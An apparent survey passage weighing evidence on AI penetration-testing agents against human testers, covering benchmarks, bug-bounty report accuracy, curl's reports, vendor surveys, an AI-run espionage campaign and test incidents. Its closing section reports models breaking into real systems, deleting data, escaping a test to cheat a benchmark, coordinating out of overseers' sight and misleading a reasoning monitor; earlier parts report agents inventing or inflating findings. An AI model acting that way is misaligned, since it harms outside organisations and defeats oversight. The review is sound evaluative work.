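Comparisons limited to web applications are older and simpler. In 2024, XBOW hired five testers from leading firms to compete with its system on its benchmark's 104 challenges. According to de Moor, they ranged from a junior tester to a principal, Federico Muttis. They had 40 hours for the whole set, or about 23 minutes per challenge.

XBOW's system and Muttis both solved 85% of the challenges. The system took 28 minutes in total, an average of about 16 seconds per challenge, so it must have worked on many at once. It did better than all five testers on the easy and medium challenges. On the hard ones, Muttis came first and the system second.

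XBOW designed the contest, paid for it and published the result, and it had a product to sell. The marking was objective, but XBOW did not count false findings, and neither the system nor the testers had to write a report that a client could rely on.

The five testers together solved 87.5% of the challenges, so the other four solved only about three that Muttis had not. On the university network, however, the testers mostly found different vulnerabilities. The results probably differ because each challenge has one planted flaw, while a large network has far more places to look than anyone can cover in ten hours. An agent that matches the best tester on the challenges therefore nearly matches the whole team, but on a large network it would still miss much of what other testers would find.

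Agents have since surpassed the human scores, as Dhakal and colleagues' runs with GPT-5.5 showed. Cobalt's *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* reports that the company's own system solved 103 of 104 challenges, but says the score "doesn't actually matter" because the challenges cover only a small part of what a tester looks for. This warning is fairly credible because it comes from a vendor with a nearly perfect score.

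### Later comparisons on web targets

Some later studies compared agents with people under conditions in which the people were almost certain to do better. Bouchari and colleagues solved all 30 of their XBOW challenges by hand before their agents solved 19, and they conclude that agents remain below human level. They reasonably criticize earlier reports of near-human results for lacking the materials needed to verify them. But they solved the challenges only to obtain reference solutions, so their own comparison isn't a contest. Even Muttis, who worked under a time limit, failed on 15% of the full set.

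Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*, from January 2026, describes a test on ten web challenges based on real break-ins, built by Wiz, a cloud security company, and the AI security firm Irregular. An experienced tester first solved all ten to make sure they were fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each solved the same nine, mostly for less than $1 per success.

On three of the nine, the models succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs. Wiz counts these as solved because an attacker can cheaply try again, but if a defender pays for only one run, it may well fail.

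The models did worse when Wiz gave them the whole domain instead of one challenge at a time. They found fewer flags, and each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site and tested each superficially, while the human tester concentrated on whatever looked promising. The challenge that no model solved required looking for leaked passwords in public code repositories, but the models kept attacking the website directly.

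Wiz also describes a real incident in which an agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding how the attacker had got in. A person then found an exposed management page in about five minutes. Wiz had given the agent a handful of locations from a limited search, and it stayed within them. The person had watched the agent fail and ran a search with almost six times as many possible locations, so the two times are not comparable. The case is still good evidence that an agent can rely too much on its starting information.

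Wiz didn't count false findings either, but it says its agents tended to report nonexistent vulnerabilities and exaggerate minor ones when they had no flag to find.

Shah's *Autonomous vs. Manual Pentesting Benchmark* describes the comparison closest to an ordinary commercial test. Aikido Security, which sells automated penetration testing, compared agents with what it says were external manual tests on four web applications in actual use. Shah, who works in Aikido's marketing department, reports that the agents found serious flaws in access control and business processes that the testers had missed, including a way to forge electronic signatures. The testers had concentrated more on secure configuration and compliance.

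The agents had the source code, but the testers did not. Shah presents this as a natural advantage of automated testing, since giving outside testers the code takes time and money. That is a fair point for a customer choosing between the two services as sold, but the difference in access makes the results nearly worthless as a comparison of ability, because a tester with the code might have found the same flaws. Shah's summary gives no figures for false findings.

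Other comparisons involve different people or different tasks. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the CAI system matched or exceeded the speed of human experts on 54 capture-the-flag challenges, but not their strategic reasoning. CAI's own developers made the comparison. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, with 2026 models, solved each of a set of challenges in under an hour. Novices and technically skilled users had almost never solved the harder levels of these challenges in eight hours using 2025 chatbots. This study does not compare agents with professional testers, and its agent had newer models than the people did.

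### Two commercial platforms under professional review

One study of web applications did count false findings, but it had no human contestants. In *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, Carettoni and Trummer of the security consultancy Doyensec ran the commercial systems of Aikido and XBOW in March and April 2026. They randomly picked two open-source applications from a list of 442, the feedback portal Fider and the photo gallery Photoview. They then bought a $4,000 test of each application from each company. Doyensec's professionals checked every report, mostly by reading the code and, where possible, by carrying out the attack.

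| Platform | Fider, valid reports | Photoview, valid reports | Both, valid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aikido | 17 of 19 | 32 of 32 | 96% |
| XBOW | 24 of 25 | 7 of 7 | 97% |

These shares match the human testers' 97% on the university network and are far above ARTEMIS's 68%. Validators and newer models may explain part of the difference from ARTEMIS, but both platforms also had the source code, which makes many claims easier to check. The reviewers also accepted real flaws that did no harm, marking them as informational. Under such a rule, some of ARTEMIS's rejected reports about exposed pages might have counted as valid.

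The reviewers disputed the platforms' severity ratings much more often than the validity of their findings. They changed the ratings of 25 of the 80 valid findings, lowering 23 of them, usually because the platform had overestimated the importance of the leaked information. On the university network, where participants and reviewers also rated findings separately, the testers were more likely to rate a flaw too low. An owner who repairs the highest-rated flaws first would lose time to inflated ratings even if every finding were valid.

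Accurate reports still take time to check. Doyensec spent 426 minutes, about seven hours, checking XBOW's reports for Fider alone. Two of those reports described the same underlying mistake as different kinds of flaw, and both counted as valid.

Aikido sponsored the study and had input into its constraints, but Carettoni and Trummer say it had no part in collecting or presenting the results. Aikido's system could log in as both an administrator and an ordinary user, while XBOW's supported only one account and used the administrator's. Flaws that let one user reach another's data are harder to find with a single account, so this difference may have lowered XBOW's count. XBOW's report on Fider also gave inconsistent totals for its findings, which left the reviewers unsure whether a person had edited it.

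Carettoni and Trummer chose not to look for flaws that both platforms had missed, since even a long review might not have found them all. The study therefore gives a good idea of how far an owner can trust the platforms' reports, but not of how much they leave out.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Human testers and agents need the same target in the same condition. On the university network, the researchers worked with the IT staff to patch the flaws that participants reported, and any patch applied between sessions would have left later participants with less to find. Earlier changes to a target can also help later testers. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target. Restoring a fresh copy before every run avoids both problems, which is difficult with a live network but easy with most web applications.

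The professional testers and the agents must also have the same access, including source code, user accounts and any earlier findings. Both should have the same instructions and know how the researchers will score them. If some agents refuse the task, the researchers should report those refusals separately from failures.

Time is harder to equalise, because eight sub-agents running for ten hours do a different amount of work from one person in the same time. An agent's hourly cost also depends on how many sub-agents run at once. *From Controlled to the Wild* recommends reporting both running time and cost, and recording when each flaw is found. Readers can then compare what each side had found after an hour or after $500. For a comparison with people, the cost should include the staff who supervise the agents and check their reports.

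The same reviewers should judge all the reports without knowing who wrote them. The matching software in *From Controlled to the Wild* pairs reports with known flaws one to one, matching as many reports as possible, so each flaw counts only once even if several reports describe it. Experts periodically examine the unmatched reports and add any real flaws to the list, and the software then rescores every participant. Updating the list is particularly important when people and agents find different flaws.

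Finally, researchers need enough people and enough runs. For two groups, *From Controlled to the Wild* recommends Welch's t-test, which compares the difference in average scores with the uncertainty in each average:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a group's average, s is its standard deviation (how widely the scores spread) and n is the number of scores. The protocol pairs this with Cohen's d, which divides the difference in averages by the typical spread to show whether the difference is large.

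On the university network, the ten testers averaged 61.2 points with a standard deviation of 28.4. Mixed-model ARTEMIS scored 95.2, which is 1.2 standard deviations above that average. But this configuration was run only once, so it has no standard deviation, and a t-test comparing it with the testers can't be calculated. Another run might have scored 95 again or only 50.

Repeated runs would also let the researchers compare the combined findings of ten runs with those of ten testers. *From Controlled to the Wild* suggests merging the distinct flaws from several runs and scoring them as one campaign. The comparison could show whether additional runs keep finding new flaws, as additional testers did.

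## Field records: bug bounties, attacks and tests that left their limits

Researchers choose or build the targets for their experiments, but agents have also worked on systems in everyday use, where mistakes have real consequences. Records of this work come from bug-bounty programmes, investigations of real attacks, and tests in which agents broke into systems they had no permission to enter. However, companies choose which records to publish, and nobody records a flaw that an agent overlooked unless someone else finds it. Field records are therefore better evidence about false findings and damage than about recall.

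### What a bug bounty counts

In a bug-bounty programme, an organisation invites outsiders to look for vulnerabilities in its systems and pays for the reports it accepts. A vulnerability disclosure programme is similar but usually pays nothing. The company HackerOne runs both kinds for many organisations.

Each report on HackerOne has a status. "Triaged" means the organisation has accepted the report, and "resolved" means it has also dealt with the flaw. "Duplicate" means the report repeats an earlier one. "Informative" means the organisation sees no need to act, and "not applicable" means it considers the report invalid or outside the programme.

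These labels record what an organisation decided to do, so they only partly indicate whether a finding is true. A report labelled "informative" may describe a real flaw that the programme's rules exclude.

### XBOW's place on the leaderboard

In 2025, XBOW's system reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the system took part in public and private programmes without source code or inside knowledge and submitted nearly 1,060 reports. XBOW lists the status of 1,044 of them.

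| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Excluding the 158 undecided reports, organisations had accepted 433 of 886, or 49%. The valid share is 72% if the duplicates also described real flaws, and 64% if duplicates are excluded. XBOW doesn't calculate a valid share. It states that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real problem, which is hard to reconcile with the 245 reports marked informative or not applicable.

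HackerOne's figures are similar. Williams reports in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that autonomous agents made more than 1,100 submissions during the platform's 2025 reporting period and that nearly half were valid. XBOW probably accounts for most of these. Cross-site scripting, which a program can check, made up 78% of the valid findings, so the figures are weak evidence of how well agents find business-logic flaws.

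The 49% partly reflects human work, because XBOW's security team reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. XBOW doesn't report how many findings the team discarded, so the system's share of valid findings could have been lower without this review.

XBOW also built software to rank potential targets and group near-identical sites, so that its system could concentrate on the most promising ones. This makes sense for a bounty hunter with hundreds of thousands of possible targets. But a customer with one application needs to know what the system would find there, and can't learn that from results on selected targets.

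A high leaderboard rank does not imply a high share of valid reports either. Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, explains in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that the leaderboard measures reputation, a score that participants build through their reports. Suppose one person submits 20 reports, all valid, and a system submits 1,000, half of them valid. The system has 25 times as many valid reports and would probably rank far higher, although an organisation has much better reason to trust a report from the person. Prins wrote that HackerOne planned to rank individuals and companies separately.

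CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting* quotes some outsiders who thought XBOW had mostly collected low-impact bugs. According to XBOW, programme owners rated 296 of its 885 recent submissions, about a third, as critical or high in severity. This only partly rebuts the criticism, because 885 is more than twice the number of reports that organisations had accepted, which means nobody had yet confirmed many of the rated reports as new, real flaws.

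### The flood of reports in 2026

Most AI-assisted reports now come from people working with models, and platforms rarely separate these from autonomous agents' reports. The 2026 figures therefore reflect the combined accuracy of people and tools.

HackerOne announced in April 2026 that submissions had grown by 76% in a year, while the share of findings it confirmed as exploitable had held steady at about 25%. For every 100 reports a year earlier, there were now 176 to check. The number of exploitable reports rose from about 25 to 44, and the number of others from about 75 to 132.

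By the third quarter, submissions were 130% above the previous year's level. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, writes that the ratio of useful reports to noise was improving, but gives no figure. HackerOne had meanwhile begun requiring proof of identity from bounty hunters and letting agents close obvious spam and duplicates. These agents now process almost half of all reports. The improvement may therefore come from better filtering as well as better reports.

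The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through its programme in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to its *Agents vs. agents*. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, so reading all of them would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. Analysts spend most of their time on reports they close as informative or not applicable. Elastic thinks its ratio of useful reports to noise has fallen, the opposite of the trend Lee describes for the platform as a whole.

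Elastic responded with agents of its own. One assesses the report, another forms an independent opinion and challenges the first, and the system then tries to reproduce promising findings in an isolated environment. The system's decisions matched those of human analysts on 85% of 764 past reports. Most reports deserve rejection, which makes high agreement easier to reach. If 70% deserved rejection, a program that rejected everything would match the analysts 70% of the time. On a smaller sample, analysts had rejected about a third of the reports the system would have accepted (68% precision). A person still makes the final decision on every report.

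The security company Wordfence runs a bug bounty programme for the website software WordPress and asks participants whether they used AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share who said yes rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by the following spring. Submissions had grown by 453% since October. Wordfence doesn't report what share of submissions were valid, so we can't tell from its figures whether accuracy changed as submissions grew.

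Accurate reports make a system safer only once somebody fixes the flaws. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports in the year to June 2026. Organisations cut their average time to fix a flaw from 135 days to 62 over two years, but the number of valid reports still open grew by 131%.

### How curl's reports changed

The most detailed public record of this change comes from curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes how many security reports turn out to be real. Because curl is not a web application and its source code is public, this record is better evidence about the accuracy of reports than about web testing.

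*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by July 2025, about 5% of the vulnerability reports the curl project had received that year had proved genuine. About 20% were "AI slop", worthless reports generated with a language model. The project ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by April the slop had stopped and the confirmed share had risen to 15–16%, slightly above its level before AI-written reports became common. Almost every report now involved AI, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

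Better models could explain the trend, but so could the end of the bounty, which removed the reward for careless reports. When Stenberg asked other projects, people from more than two dozen, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend. This makes better tools the more likely main cause, although Stenberg calls the poll unscientific.

Curl's maintainers have also judged the results of three reviews involving AI companies or their models. Heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* describes the first, a scan with Claude Mythos. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits did the second in cooperation with OpenAI, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The third used Anthropic's scanning service for free software, which Stenberg assesses in detail in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

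| Review | Issues reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 | 1 at the time of writing |
| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 |

In the November review, 5 of the 45 reported vulnerabilities (11%) were valid. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was completely wrong, with a proposed repair that would have created the flaw it warned about. Although 41 of the reports (91%) identified a real problem, 40 were false findings under a strict definition, mainly because the models classified ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

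The 11% also depends on how curl's maintainers classify reports. They had recently raised their standard for the lowest severity level, so some reports that they now class as bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities in April. The two percentages alone therefore don't establish that AI-assisted reports became less accurate during the year.

According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), the curl project was receiving more than one security report a day in May, four to five times the rate in 2024. In April, Stenberg expected the project to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but the maintainers had confirmed 81 by November. The maintainers say they are overloaded, and since 26 October they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers can help with them, even though attackers can read the reports too.

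### What surveys of practitioners add

Surveys can reach organisations that publish no records, but companies with a product to sell funded the main ones. The most widely reported survey, from June 2026, comes from Cobalt, which sells human-led penetration tests. It sampled 455 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 500 employees (Salivio, 2026, *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws*).

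Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) states that 78% of security teams had experienced false negatives (real flaws missed) from automated tools. This is the share of teams that knew of at least one miss, not the share of flaws that the tools missed. A team that learned of one missed flaw in a hundred tests would count the same as a team whose tool missed most flaws. Human testers also miss flaws, as the professionals on the university network did.

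Support for full automation in Cobalt's surveys fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, when 47% of respondents preferred a mixture of automation and human work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds*. A 20-point drop between two samples of about 450 people is far too large to be sampling error, but Cobalt surveyed different people each year, so some of the change could reflect who answered. The questions also covered automated tools in general, including ordinary scanners as well as agent teams.

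Other vendors' survey results also suit the products they sell. *The New Standard*, from Synack, reports that 64% of firms prefer AI testing with human validation, which Synack sells. Pentest-Tools.com, which sells testing software, surveyed 158 practitioners for *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026) and found that only 20.3% had a workflow for sorting large numbers of AI-generated findings. That result is consistent with the backlogs at HackerOne and Elastic, but all 158 already used AI tools, so the sample leaves out people who had tried them and given them up.

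### An espionage campaign with human supervisors

Attackers have used agent teams against real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

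The attackers divided the work much as a penetration-testing team does. Their software split each operation into tasks, gave them to several Claude sub-agents and combined the results. Anthropic estimates that the agents carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, including the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and the final choice of which data to take. In one illustration, the agents work for one to four hours and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing what they found.

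Anthropic calls the attack largely free of human intervention, which describes who did the work better than who controlled it. The 80–90% figure is an estimate of the agents' share of the work, and a person's brief decision to proceed could matter more than hours of scanning.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's statement is fairly credible because it reflects badly on its own model. But Anthropic gives no count of true and false claims, so Claude's share of valid findings can't be compared with ARTEMIS's.

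Outside critics objected that Anthropic had published no technical evidence, such as network records, that would let other investigators check its account. Only Anthropic could see the activity on its service, so the estimate of 80–90% rests on its word. Critics also asked why a Chinese group that needed secrecy would use an American company's service when it could have used Chinese models. This objection is weaker, since the group may have wanted a more capable model.

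A later case suggests that the approach has spread. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who used several agents to compromise thousands of login details in under six hours.

### Tests that reached real systems

An owner's permission covers only the systems in scope, so a reliable tester has to stay within that scope. Solve rates and the share of reports that are valid don't measure this. An agent could break into an unrelated company on the way to a flag and still be counted as solving the task, and an accurate report of that company's flaws could still be counted as valid.

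In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models entered real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Each of the seven runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours and involved a single Claude agent, so the incidents were not failures of coordination within a team.

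Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after failing to abandon its task.

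Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, but the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

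Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. None of the original instructions had specified which systems were in scope, although this is normally settled before a penetration test begins. Clear limits might have prevented this incident, but the Mythos 5 experiments are a reason not to rely on instructions alone.

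It is hard to estimate how often agents would behave this way. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 runs, but that total includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it had any reason to attack something there. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The simulation was designed to provoke the behaviour, and the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated.

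Meta confirmed a similar case in August 2026. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the case to a configuration error. Willison (2026) quotes Meta's statement that the testing firm Irregular had accidentally given "one of our models" internet access. Irregular also ran the environment in the first three incidents that Anthropic disclosed. Meta's wording suggests a single agent, although one model can run as several.

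In OpenAI's case, two models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Fortune (2026) reports that the models had been using an internal message board to help each other without OpenAI's knowledge. Restricting each agent separately may therefore not be enough if the agents can share what they learn.

In a July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents that were deliberately given internet access took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The report's mention of several agents doesn't establish that they worked as a team. Isolating a test from the internet would prevent such harm, but a penetration tester working on a live application usually needs a connection, so limits on the agent's actions have to work while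 it is online.

Such failures can also easily go unrecorded. Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January 2026 and was discovered only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic later tested whether automated monitors would catch the behaviour. Monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably detected it, but a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A validator can make the same mistake if it relies on an agent's account of a finding instead of checking the target. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for its own investigation.
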